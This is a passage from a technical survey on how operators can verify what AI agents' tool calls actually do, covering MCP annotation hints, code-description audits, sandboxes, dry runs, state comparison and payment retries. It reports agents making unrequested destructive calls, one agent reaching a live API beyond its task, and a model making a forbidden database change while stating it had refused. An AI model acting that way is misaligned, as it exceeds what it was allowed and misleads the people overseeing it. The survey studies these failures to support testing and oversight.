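Neither study tested whether the hints were true. The closest evidence concerns tools' descriptions, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared with the code behind them. They treat a tool $T$ as a description, including its name and input schema, together with an implementation, and define an inconsistency as

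$$\text{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the tool's function and $\Psi$ is its effects on the environment. Each has a claimed version, taken from the tool's description, and an actual version, taken from its implementation. A tool is inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ, or if it has any effect that the description does not disclose.

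The formula requires a description of a tool's function to match the code exactly, so claiming too much is an error, but a description of its effects only has to include everything that happens. An author who declared every conceivable effect would therefore always pass the effects test, though the declaration would be about as informative as MCP's default values.

Shi and colleagues divide undeclared side effects into three subtypes, illustrated with a tool whose description is "Search local files by name."

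| Subtype | Condition | What the search tool also does |
|---|---|---|
| Resource overconsumption | An undeclared use of resources costs more than a threshold $\tau$ | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | An undeclared effect changes lasting state | Opens the searched folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | Sensitive data flows to an outside destination without disclosure | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

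These subtypes suit tools that run on a user's computer. The shop's undeclared refund would count as a state mutation only if the payment company's records were part of the environment. The email to the customer doesn't fit any of the three subtypes well.

To apply the definition at scale, Shi and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker. It gathers the code of each tool's main function and of the project's own helper functions, up to three calls deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. It gives the code and the description to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks separately whether the two are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a further query compares the reasons given for each. Asking both questions matters because, on real tools, the model missed more than half of the inconsistencies when asked only about consistency.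 When asked only about inconsistency, it found them all, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false.

The researchers ran the detector on 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 of them, or 9.93%. Among the 17,030 tools that had a description to check, the rate was 11.20%. Just over a third of the servers had at least one flagged tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases, so an operator can avoid much of the problem by not using tools from a few careless publishers.

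Most of the flagged tools had a mismatched function, typically one that was in the description but missing from the code. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, just under 3% of those with a description. Some cases are serious. One tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order first, but the code contains no approval step. Another tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploads the document to an outside service.

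#### How accurate the detector is

Two of the researchers checked 400 results by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 missed inconsistencies among 200 cleared ones. The detector's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was therefore 96.00%, and its recall (the share of inconsistencies it caught) was 97.46%.

The recall figure overstates recall across the full set of tools, because half of the checked sample was flagged, compared with only about a ninth of all described tools. If 2.5% of cleared tools are actually inconsistent, as in the sample, the detector missed about 380 of the 15,123 it cleared. It would then have caught about 1,830 of 2,210 inconsistent tools, a recall of roughly 83%, and the true rate of inconsistency would be about 13% of described tools. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five observed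 misses, and the sample is compatible with a recall anywhere from 68% to 94%. The 9.93% inconsistency rate is probably somewhat low.

It also doesn't show how often annotation hints are false, which remains unmeasured. An author could write a vague description and four correct hints, or an accurate description and wrong hints copied from a template.

### What reading the code can establish

Shi and colleagues read the code of MCP servers without running it, and many such servers only wrap somebody else's API. Suppose an independent developer publishes a tool for the constructed shop, and its main function is this:

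```
def cancel_order(order_id):
    reply = requests.post(f"{SHOP}/orders/{order_id}/cancel")
    return reply.json()["status"]
```

A reader can see from these lines that the tool sends one request to one address and passes on only the order ID. It doesn't write to the user's disk or retry after a failure. If the description claimed that the tool asks for approval first, the reader would know that was false, at least for this function.

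The refund, the email, the stock update and the warehouse notice all happen in the shop's own software, which someone reading the wrapper cannot see. The wrapper's code would look the same if cancelling had no side effects. Reading it can therefore prove that the wrapper itself causes an undeclared effect, but cannot rule out others in a closed service that it calls. A description judged "consistent" by this method may still omit everything the remote service does, which is another reason to treat the measured rate of undeclared side effects as a minimum.

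The operator of a hosted server may also be running code that differs from the published version. The user of an installed package can at least inspect the files on their own machine. Only someone with access to the remote service's code, usually its maintainers, can trace a request through to the refund.

### Do models act on the hints?

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, tested whether true declarations of effects change what a model does. They used the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark in which a model carries out a user's requests through 128 functions of simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. The benchmark's function descriptions do not mention effects. They worked out the effects, mostly by running the functions in the simulators, and added them to the descriptions using the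 names of three MCP hints (read-only, destructive and idempotent). They did not tell the models to use this information.

Eight models were tested on the same 800 conversations with and without the hints. Seven were open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the eighth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Average accuracy changed by 1.9 percentage points for Hammer2.1-7B and by less than one point for each of the other seven models. None of the differences was statistically significant.

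However, accuracy may be the wrong measure of the labels' benefit. In the benchmark's basic category, 322 of the 734 turns require a destructive call that the user has requested, so a "destructive" label is no reason to refuse. A model that asks for permission fails the turn because the scripted user never replies. A better measure is the number of unrequested destructive calls the models made.

| Model | Unrequested destructive calls without hints | With hints |
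|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 201 | 193 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 266 | 260 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 241 | 238 |
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 301 |
| Falcon3-7B | 366 | 464 |

The count fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five, two of which appear in the table. The rises may be noise, since the significance tests cover passed conversations, not these counts. Still, there is no evidence here that the hints made the models more careful.

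These results may not generalise far. The study did not test hints with any of the much stronger models that exist. Explicitly telling the models to check the hints before acting might also have changed the result, but Kovalenko and Redchych did not try this. The hints also differed slightly from the scoring, as they marked 17 functions as destructive, while the final count used a list of 24 that also included, for example, moving a file.

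Models do respond to other changes in a tool's description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models shown several equivalent servers chose the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. When tools do the same job, the wording is almost the only basis for choosing between them. In the leaderboard's tasks there is often only one suitable function, so a hint can help only by making the model hesitate.

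Models seem to hesitate rarely before destructive calls. In a separate set of runs without hints, Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who did answer questions. Haiku got a "yes" before 3.8% of its destructive calls, and the other models did so before at most 1.4% of theirs. Most of the models' questions were to clarify the request.

### Hints as input to the client program

Defenders of the hints can reply that the test examined how the model responds to them, whereas the Model Context Protocol project describes them as mainly for the client. A client can skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, and retry an idempotent one after a failure. These are fixed rules in ordinary software, so they work whether or not the model takes the hints into account.

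Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the hints in MCP tool annotations to decide when to show a confirmation dialog and when to apply the user's general approval policy, according to the third-party guide *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026). The guide adds that Codex CLI's actual security comes from a sandbox, which restricts what the program can do on the machine regardless of any label.

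The reply explains why a null result in eight models doesn't make the hints useless, and the low rate of permission-seeking is itself a reason to have the client ask instead. But relying on the client makes the accuracy of the hints matter more. A false `readOnlyHint` does no harm if the model ignores it, but a client that relies on it skips the confirmation step that would have protected the user. Under the specification, clients should rely only on hints from trusted servers, yet by the project's own account most clients trust any server the user has installed.

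Clients also use the annotations less than the design allows. In early 2026, the project surveyed the field and found no MCP client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

If a tool has no hints, a client that strictly applies the defaults would ask for approval before every call to it. About half of the tools in the registry are unlabelled, and many calls to them would be harmless lookups. People who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. Developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction, and many rely on sandboxes instead. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting local files, but it won't prevent the refund if it lets the agent reach the shop's API.

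Approval rules based on hints also apply only to calls made through labelled tools. An agent with a general tool for running commands can send any HTTP request its credentials allow, and the client receives only a command. The PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly this way, so a correct label on a volume-deletion tool would have made no difference.

An operator whose agent uses a few dozen tools can write the effect declarations and configure the client to follow them instead of the ones the server sends. The operator then doesn't have to trust a stranger's labels, but does need independent evidence of what each call does.

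## Running actions in test accounts and simulated services

An operator can get independent evidence of what an API call does by making the call where a mistake would do little harm, then looking for changes. The options are a test account, a simulated service and a dry run. Developers often call any of these a "sandbox", but they differ in whose software handles the request and how much of that software runs.

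When a call is made from a test account, the provider's own software handles it, either on the real service or on the provider's test copy. A simulated service is a stand-in that testers build themselves, so it behaves the way they think the original does. In a dry run, the caller asks the service to report what a call would do without carrying it out.

For the constructed shop, a test account would be a merchant account filled with invented orders. A simulated service might be a few hundred lines of the tester's own code and a table of orders. A dry run would be the ordinary cancellation request with an extra parameter, if the shop's developers had built support for it.

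### What providers leave out

The payment company Stripe offers test accounts called sandboxes. Stripe's *Test your integration* describes them as isolated from a merchant's live account. No money moves in them, and the card networks are not involved. Stripe's *Testing use cases* adds that test and live modes cannot use each other's objects, so a test product cannot end up in a live payment. Stripe's *Sandboxes* gives coding agents a command that creates an anonymous sandbox with working credentials and no registration.

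Tests are not completely isolated from one another. Stripe warns that information attached to a test card can affect later tests with the same card, and recommends a different card for each independent scenario. It also tells developers not to use test environments for load testing.

Other payment providers also list how their sandboxes differ from production. Paddle requires approval of a seller's website in live accounts but not in its sandbox. According to Modern Treasury's *Ledgers Sandbox Overview*, the company's ledger sandbox differs very little from production, apart from lower request limits and any ledger entries that depend on simulated payments.

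A test account can still affect real people. According to Dodo Payments' *test mode vs live mode*, the company's test mode sends real emails to whatever customer addresses the tester enters, so copying in the live customer list would result in emails to real customers. Test subscriptions also keep renewing on schedule, so new test payments can appear weeks after anyone last ran a test.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, stores objects that describe what should be running, and most requests create or change one of these objects. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server handles a dry run much like any other request but doesn't save the result. It fills in default values, validates the object, passes it through "admission controllers" (programs that can alter or reject a request) and returns the final version.

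Admission controllers can have side effects. For example, *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document for dry runs, describes how the quota controller adjusts the remaining quota as it handles a request. The server therefore processes a dry run only if every admission controller has declared that it has no side effects in that mode. These declarations are like those in MCP, except that the server acts on them, and a false one could let a dry run change something.

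A dry run in Kubernetes skips everything that would normally happen after an object is saved. According to Knative, which runs on top of Kubernetes, no controllers act on the object, no containers start and the server contacts no external systems. A successful dry run confirms that the request is valid and shows what the server would store, but it doesn't show whether the program would start.

A dry run of this kind for order 1042 would return the order with its status set to "cancelled", without any information about the refund, the email, the stock or the warehouse. Gaikwad's sample preview of archiving a project is more informative because it also includes the predicted notifications. But someone has to write the code that makes these predictions, and the predictions can differ from what the real code does. Kubernetes avoids much of this problem by running the real code and stopping before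 the last step.

### Comparing the state before and after a call

A test account or simulated service lets an API call run to completion. State comparison means recording a system's data before and after a call and listing the differences. A careful comparison has six steps.

1. Choose which systems to watch and how long to wait after the call.
2. Record their data twice without making the call, and note the fields that change by themselves, such as clocks and counters.
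3. Make the call once, and keep the response.
4. Wait, record the data again, and list every record that has appeared, disappeared or changed.
5. Repeat the identical call and compare again. Any further change means that the call is not idempotent.
6. Restore the original data, vary one argument, and go through the steps again.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the call, but in a test account that nobody else is using, the state before the call is a good substitute. In a live account, another customer's purchase can hide the change in stock that the call caused. The second step catches most of the remaining problems.

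Suppose a tester applies this to order 1042 in a test account, reading the orders and products through the shop's API. The list of differences might be:

```
orders/1042.status        "paid" -> "cancelled"
orders/1042.updated_at    09:14  -> 09:31
products/77.available     12     -> 14
```

The comparison showed the release of stock, which was not in the response. But it missed three of the five effects because they do not appear in the data the tester recorded.

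| Effect of cancelling order 1042 | Found by comparing the shop's data? | What else the tester could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Order marked cancelled | Yes | |
| Two units released into stock | Yes | |
| Card refunded | No | The payment company's sandbox, for the shop's refund request |
| Customer emailed | No | An inbox that the tester owns, used as the customer's address |
| Warehouse notified | No | A stand-in for the warehouse's server, if the shop lets a test merchant choose the address |

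If the shop kept a readable record of refunds, the comparison would probably show a new entry, but that entry would prove no more than a refund number in the response would.

The same gaps affect the repeated call in step five. A second cancellation might leave the orders and stock unchanged but cause the shop to send another email, and a tester without access to the inbox would wrongly record the call as idempotent. The comparison can also come too early. A volume deleted through Railway's API stays in the listings for 48 hours, so a comparison made after a minute would make the deletion appear to have failed.

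### Classifying 128 functions by running them

Kovalenko and Redchych used state comparison to work out the effect declarations for their test of whether hints change a model's behaviour. In earlier work, they had labelled functions by hand and found the labels error-prone. This time they ran all 128 functions of the benchmark's simulated services and recorded each simulator's data before and after every call, including fields the benchmark ignores.

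The calls came from the benchmark's 800 reference solutions, from 4,388 logged conversations in which models had made realistic mistakes, and from probes. The probes called each function from up to 40 different starting states, stopping after 20 successes. A function counted as a write if any successful call changed the data, and as idempotent if an immediate repeat never changed anything further.

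The final count was 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Some results were unexpected. Deleting a file, creating a folder and cancelling a share order were all idempotent, because a second attempt fails without doing anything, but copying a file was not. The `cd` command, which changes the current folder, is idempotent when it enters a named folder but not when it moves up a level. It is also hard to classify as a read or a write, and the totals count it as a read although it changes a hidden field.

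One function, meant to fetch the temperature from a weather site, returns an error by design. It changed nothing in 82 failed calls, so it was declared a read. That is reasonable for the simulator, but the failed calls don't show what a working version would do.

The simulators also omit some consequences of actions. In them, contacting customer support changes no data, and placing a share order does not reduce the account's balance. State comparison is accurate for the simulator in both cases, but its results would be badly wrong for a real brokerage. Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge the problem and rely on human judgement for such cases.

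#### What counts as destructive

Running a function can show that it removed an entry, but not whether the removal should be labelled "destructive". Kovalenko and Redchych used nearly the same definition of the word as the one given earlier, but also counted physical actions such as braking a car. Then they and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, labelled the functions separately.

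All four annotators, two humans and two models, agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.75. In three cases, both humans disagreed with both models. Only the models regarded overwriting a file's contents as deletion and thought that filing a support ticket reaches other people, while only the humans thought that removing an empty folder was destructive. One model also disagreed with the other three annotators about cancelling an order.

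Kovalenko and Redchych resolved the annotators' disagreements by labelling a function destructive if any annotator had, which gave 24 functions. By these labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 unrequested destructive calls without hints, compared with 70 by the first annotator's narrower list. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the labels are adequate for comparing models but not for stating how often a model does damage.

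### Checking tools against their own descriptions

To tell whether a tool works as advertised, a tester needs something to compare the list of differences with. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, turned tools' descriptions into contracts that a program can check. A contract's clauses state what must be true before a call, what the call should change, what it should leave unchanged and which arguments should affect the result. Each clause cites the text it comes from, if there is any. The checker makes calls chosen to test the clauses and compares the data before and after each call.

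One audit covered 34 tools from four agent benchmarks: MedAgentBench (medical records), tau2-bench (customer service), AgentDojo (security) and MM-ToolSandbox (tasks involving images). It sorted defects into six classes.

| Defect class | What goes wrong | Example in a released benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is missing | MedAgentBench's writes to medical records |
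| Unenforced precondition | The tool runs when its stated conditions are false | tau2-bench adds data to a suspended phone line |
| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter makes no difference to the data | AgentDojo drops the end time of a car rental, but repeats it in the success message |
| Partial effect | Some advertised changes happen and others do not | tau2-bench cancels a flight booking without releasing the seats |
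| Invariant break | A permitted series of calls leaves the data in a state that should be impossible | None found |
| Reset leak | Data from an earlier test survives a reset | None found |

One check tested `refuel_data`, a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's plan. According to its description, the phone line must be active, so the checker requested 40 gigabytes for a suspended line in the simulated data. The tool reported success, raised the line's allowance from 0 to 40 gigabytes and created a draft bill for $80. Someone had commented out the status check in the source code.

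None of tau2-bench's reference solutions refuels a suspended line, so replaying them would never reveal the defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore constructed 1,120 sequences of tool calls that suspend the line, refuel it and resume it. The benchmark's scoring program gave every sequence full marks, but all of them failed after the researchers repaired the tool to refuse to refuel a suspended line. They don't estimate how often agents follow such a sequence.

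#### A write that never happens

MedAgentBench's tools are a more serious case. When an agent sends a request to add something to a simulated patient's record, the test program checks that the request is well formed and returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully". No code in the benchmark performs the write. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

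The scoring program then treats the success message as evidence that the write took place. It does not read the new entry back from the record in any of the 150 tasks that call for an action. The published success rates on these tasks, which run as high as 71.33%, therefore measure whether agents composed the right request. That is a legitimate measure, but a reader could easily take "action success rate" to mean that records changed. State comparison would reveal the missing write on the first call.

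The flight booking has a similar problem. A tester who checked only the cancelled booking would see the right status. The tester would have to include the seats in the comparison to notice that the airline could not sell them again, just as a tester of the shop would have to include the stock.

#### Why the checker missed most planted faults

To measure the checker, Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in working tools. The checker caught 11 of the faults they could score and missed 33. In 29 of the misses, a clause in the contract covered the fault, but a separate set of test calls revealed no difference in behaviour. The contract had no relevant clause in only two of the misses.

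Some of those 29 faults may have been inert, meaning that no call could have revealed them. The contracts were good enough to catch the rest, but the test calls never reached the conditions in which those faults would show. For example, a tester can know that a refund must never exceed the price paid but not think to try an order that used both a gift card and a discount.

False alarms were rarer, though the evidence is mixed. All 25 alarms on planted faults were correct, but the checker also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one, it changed a hotel date only by adding the seconds, got the same booking and reported that the tool ignored the date. Tests that vary one argument at a time need values that ought to produce different results.

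Reading the source code found more than running the tools did. Seven of the eight main findings came from manual reading and the other from an automatic scan of the code. Running the tools mainly confirmed them. In a later audit of twelve AgentDojo tools, running them did reveal a new problem. One tool is documented as removing cancelled events from the calendar, but they still appear in listings and searches. Outside testers of a closed service can't read its code, so they have to rely on the weaker method of running it.

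With that audit and one other, Bellibatlu and colleagues checked all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data and found that at least 5 differ from their descriptions. There is no comparable figure for the other three benchmarks because the tools audited there were not a representative sample. The checker missed many planted faults, so its failure to find faults in the remaining tools is weak evidence that they work as described.

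### How much clean trials prove

Suppose a tester cancels 20 test orders and no cancellation triggers a second refund. If a second refund happens with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$, so 20 clean trials are compatible with a second refund on almost one cancellation in seven.

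| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the effect's frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A shop that cancels 10,000 orders a year would want a bound much lower than 14%, because even at 0.1% it could pay ten customers twice.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and software tests often violate both assumptions. If a simulator always gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, 20 identical calls amount to one trial. More calls add information only if the tester varies something that could matter, such as the payment method or the number of items. If the shop refunds twice only when the customer paid with two cards, no number of trials with one card can put an upper limit on how often double refunds happen in real use.

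The bound is most useful when the tester draws the trials at random from real requests, for instance by replaying a sample of last month's cancellations in a test account. If the tester invents the cases, listing the conditions covered is better than quoting a percentage.

#### Why a single run of an agent can miss damage

The discussion so far has covered what a fixed call does, but an agent may choose different calls each time it receives the same task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured this variation with 2,128 runs of nine models in a simulated company's customer service and IT systems. Each run began with a fresh database. Afterwards, a program compared the full database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the task's scope.

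Even the worst combinations of model and task caused damage in only 12 of 16 runs. Among the 13 combinations in the development set that sometimes caused damage, a single run would miss the damage 80% of the time on average. For the models that Khurdi held back until the end, the average was 57.5%, but it came from only five combinations, fewer than the minimum set in advance.

The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs (about 16%). At that rate, a single test run would show no damage 84% of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. Much stronger models have come out since, and their rates may differ, but the same calculation applies.

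Khurdi designed the tasks so that agents would do damage fairly often but not always. This partly explains why no task failed every time, and it means the rates are of little use for estimating how often agents do damage in everyday work. The finding about single runs is more reliable because it requires only that some agents do damage some of the time.

The study also shows the value of recording the whole database. In one task, an agent must wait for a board to approve a change request. The simulated company's own checks tested whether the agent had moved the request forward or reopened a related incident. They passed all 21 damaging runs in which the agent left the request's status unchanged but altered other things, such as the request's description or plan. The full database comparison caught these runs. It also caught Llama-3.3-70B making the forbidden change while stating that it had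 refused in 12 of 16 runs, which anyone reading only the transcripts would have counted as safe.

Repeating one task does not show how an agent will do on others. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them, so its reliability clearly varied from task to task. Many failed attempts also made valid calls that changed data and ended without an error, so the lack of an error message was a poor sign of success.

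### From a test to production

A tester who applies a test result to production assumes that the code, settings, data, permissions and connected services are the same in every way that matters. The tester needs fewer of these assumptions to conclude that an effect can occur than to conclude that it can't. If repeating a cancellation sends a second email in the provider's test copy of the service, it can probably do so in the live service too. If the test sends no second email, the tester can safely expect the same in production only if nothing there could trigger one.

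#### The same code

A tester using a test account has to rely on the provider's claim that it behaves like the live service. Paddle says that core functionality is the same in its sandbox and live accounts, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it, but customers can't inspect the software behind either. Stripe has cautioned that its test tooling is for checking how an application responds to various payment outcomes, and isn't meant to represent every type of object in the live service.

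A simulated service runs different code from the real one, so its builder has to show that the two behave alike. For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. They captured 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts and compared the simulated responses with the real ones in detail. They found 11 recurring kinds of error in the simulations and 65 surprising behaviours in the real services.

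Most of the errors concerned the form of a response, such as an empty field that the real service leaves out. But one kind affected what calls did, because the simulation changed its data by the wrong rules. Li and colleagues fixed all 11 kinds before testing any agents and documented two differences they chose to keep.

This is a better basis for trust than most simulations have, but it has limits. The Gmail simulation had only 33 captured pairs to cover 62 operations, which left many operations without a recorded example, let alone one for each way they can fail. The simulations also omit rate limits, delays and simultaneous use. Because the method compares responses, it can't detect effects that don't show up in any response.

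Simulations built from recorded traffic are particularly unreliable in unusual cases. Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested them on a demonstration shop whose payment service declines any charge above $100. The simulations approved a charge of $100.01 because no recording contained a refusal. Across 110 test scenarios in three systems, such simulations returned the values that the calling program relied on in at most 1% of scenarios. This was partly because the recordings omitted the contents of responses, but even when given real contents, the strongest recording-based method reached only 7%.

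Zhang did much better by having a language model answer each request as it arrived. With access to the real service's source code, the model matched the important values in 93% of scenarios. Without the code, it matched them in 18%, and most people who build agents on somebody else's API don't have the code.

Errors in a simulation can also make an agent look safer than it is. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a simulated asset manager to see whether an agent under pressure would email clients who had not consented to marketing. During pilot runs, the simulation returned wrong results in four ways without any error message:

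- A search in a format that it did not recognise returned no matches.
- A search with a misspelled field name ignored the filter and returned the whole database.
- Every client's portfolio showed the same plausible figures.
- Broad searches returned only the first 50 contacts, who happened to be the ones the agent was allowed to email.

The last fault made it impossible for the agent to reach the wrong people. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the simulation might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test, and then discarded 45 pilot runs in addition to six already invalidated. A script now runs 15 checks on the simulation before each experiment. Similar checks are worthwhile for any simulated service, such as sending a request that should cause harm and confirming that it does.

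#### The same settings and data

These premises are easier to check because much of the information belongs to the operator. Sellers who move from Paddle's sandbox to a live account have to recreate their product catalogue and notification settings, and either step can introduce differences between the two accounts. A merchant who tests cancellations with automatic refunds on does not learn how cancellations work in an account with them off. Exporting and comparing both accounts' settings would reveal such differences, at least in settings that the provider lets customers see.

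Test data tends to be tidier than live data, which contains partly shipped orders, customers with two profiles and records from before the last redesign. The defect in `refuel_data` was found only because the simulated data included a suspended line. A tester can copy the structure of awkward live records into the test account and replace the names and addresses with invented ones. Skipping the replacement would be unwise, given Dodo's test emails.

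#### The same permissions

Test accounts normally use separate credentials, so a trial with a test key doesn't establish what a live key can do. The live key may belong to a different role or cover more of the organisation. The shop's agent might be unable to cancel another merchant's orders in the test account only because that account has no other merchants.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A credential used during testing may also work on live data, as did the token that PocketOS's agent used during its staging task. Stripe's separate modes protect against this, and a tester should look for an equivalent before the first trial. The tester can check safely by reading the token's permissions or trying to fetch a harmless live record with it. If the fetch succeeds, the environment is not isolated, and the tester should stop.

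#### The same connected services

Test accounts usually don't reproduce an action's effects outside the provider's systems. They are safe largely because the provider has disconnected them from banks, warehouses and other outside parties. This removes the same effects that the shop's response and database don't show. For example, a refund in Stripe's sandbox can confirm that the shop's software sends the right refund request, but not that a bank accepts the refund, that the money reaches a card that has since expired, or how long that takes.

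Tests can also miss effects that depend on timing and volume. Two agents that cancel the same order at the same moment may trigger two refunds, even if sequential requests never would. Simulations that handle one request at a time won't reproduce this, and providers discourage customers from load testing in test environments.

A tester could close part of the gap by buying something cheap from the live shop with their own card and email address, then cancelling the order. This would show a real refund and a real email, though only for one order, one bank and one day. Such trials aren't always allowed. Stripe's terms, for example, prohibit testing in live mode with real card details. Where a trial is impossible, evidence about the refund, the email and the warehouse has to come from checking the calls the agent makes during its actual work.

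## Finding out whether a call took effect

An agent working on live data can check the results of each call it makes, but what it should check for depends on how far the call has progressed. A service has accepted a call once it has received the request, and has applied it once the change exists in the service's data. The effects are final when nothing in the normal course of business will reverse them.

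These stages can be days apart. Railway accepts a volume deletion at once and applies it 48 hours later. The constructed shop sets order 1042 to "cancelled" within a second, but the payment company may only have accepted the refund by then, and a bank can still reject it.

An agent may be unable to tell at first whether a payment will become final. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test for agents that handle payments, contains 45 pairs of cases. In each pair, one payment later goes through and the other fails for good. At the moment of decision, however, the four systems the agent can consult show the same data for both, and the lookups that should settle the matter return "unknown". An agent that books both as paid is therefore wrong about one of them. The data is only certain to match at that moment, so an agent that waits and checks again might see a difference.

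### A lost reply to an invoice payment

Suppose an agent uses a payment company's API to pay a supplier's €1,200 invoice. The company receives the request, moves the money and sends a confirmation, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived, so it can't tell whether the payment went through.

Trofimov and Novikov call their separate record of events and observations an effect history. In it, the caller's observation of each attempt is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". If the agent retries the payment, the history looks like this:

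| Step | Event in the world | Caller's observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends attempt 1 | |
| 2 | €1,200 leaves the account | |
| 3 | | Attempt 1: unknown |
| 4 | The agent sends attempt 2 | |
| 5 | Another €1,200 leaves the account | |
| 6 | | Attempt 2: confirmed |

If the caller has one confirmed payment but the account was charged twice, the effect is duplicated. This is one of eight "anomalies" that Trofimov and Novikov say a safe history must not contain. A retry can also have a different effect from the original call. For example, if a tool has a language model write and send a letter, a retry may send the recipient a second letter that contradicts the first.

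The agent could instead assume that the payment succeeded, mark the invoice as paid and close the job. If the request never arrived, the supplier remains unpaid and nobody is looking into it. Trofimov and Novikov call this a missing committed effect. They don't use the term when an agent forgets to pay, which is a planning error, or when it closes the job knowing that the payment failed, which they blame on the caller's own procedure.

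A cautious agent that doesn't know whether a €1,200 payment went through might request a refund. If the payment never happened, the agent would be claiming back money that nobody had paid. Issuing a refund without knowing is an anomaly called an orphaned compensation, even if the payment did go through and the refund turns out to be correct. A refund operation that looks up the original payment, and pays out only if it finds one, avoids the problem.

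The other five anomalies can occur even when every reply arrives:

- An abandoned job leaves an effect behind, like the non-refundable flight in the travel example.
- An effect happens too early, as when an offer letter goes out before an approval that is later denied.
- One part of a plan relies on another that the agent then undoes. For example, invitations may name a meeting room whose reservation the agent has cancelled.
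- Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same document from the same starting version.
- An outsider acts on something that the agent later withdraws, which is the phantom compensation described earlier.

### Why the caller needs the service's help

When databases share a transaction, its outcome can also be unknown, but a recovery protocol settles it. A third-party API usually has no such protocol. Trofimov and Novikov argue that without one, a caller cannot always finish its job safely.

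1. Messages can go missing, so the same timeout can follow a payment that happened and one that did not.
2. The caller can act only on what it has observed, so it must do the same thing in both cases.
3. To finish the job, it has to retry the payment, treat it as made, refund it or abandon the job as it stands.
4. If the payment happened, retrying pays twice and abandoning the job leaves a stray payment. If it did not, treating it as made leaves the supplier unpaid, and a refund returns money that nobody paid.
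5. The service offers nothing that would tell the two cases apart or make one action right in both.

Every way of finishing the job therefore goes wrong in one of the two cases. Waiting does no harm, but it leaves the job unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov present this as a consequence of their definitions and leave a formal proof to future work.

The fifth premise is the easiest to doubt, because many payment APIs let a caller list recent payments. If the list is current and the request is no longer in flight, the list shows whether the payment went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that reading is not enough when the original request may still be in flight.

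The proof compares two worlds after a timeout at time $t_0$, one where the request never runs and one where it runs at $t_0 + \delta$. Reads may be out of date by up to $\lambda$. If the caller always completes the job in the first world within time $T$, it must resend the request by $t_0 + T$. When $\delta > T + \lambda$, everything it has read by then is the same in both worlds, so it also resends in the second, where the original request then runs as well. If a caller always finishes within five minutes and reads lag by 30 seconds, a payment delayed by six minutes will go out twice.

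Without further help, a caller can find out whether its call took effect only if the service guarantees that no request runs more than $\Delta$ after the timeout. The caller can then wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and read. Li notes that few APIs publish such a limit.

#### What help is enough

Any one of three features would remove the fifth premise. An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out the request at most once per key and answers repeats with the original outcome. If it silently dropped repeats, it would prevent a double payment, but the caller still wouldn't know whether the first payment had succeeded.

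A status endpoint is an address where the caller can look up the outcome of an operation. It must distinguish "failed and can no longer run" from "not found", since it may also return "not found" for a payment that is still being processed.

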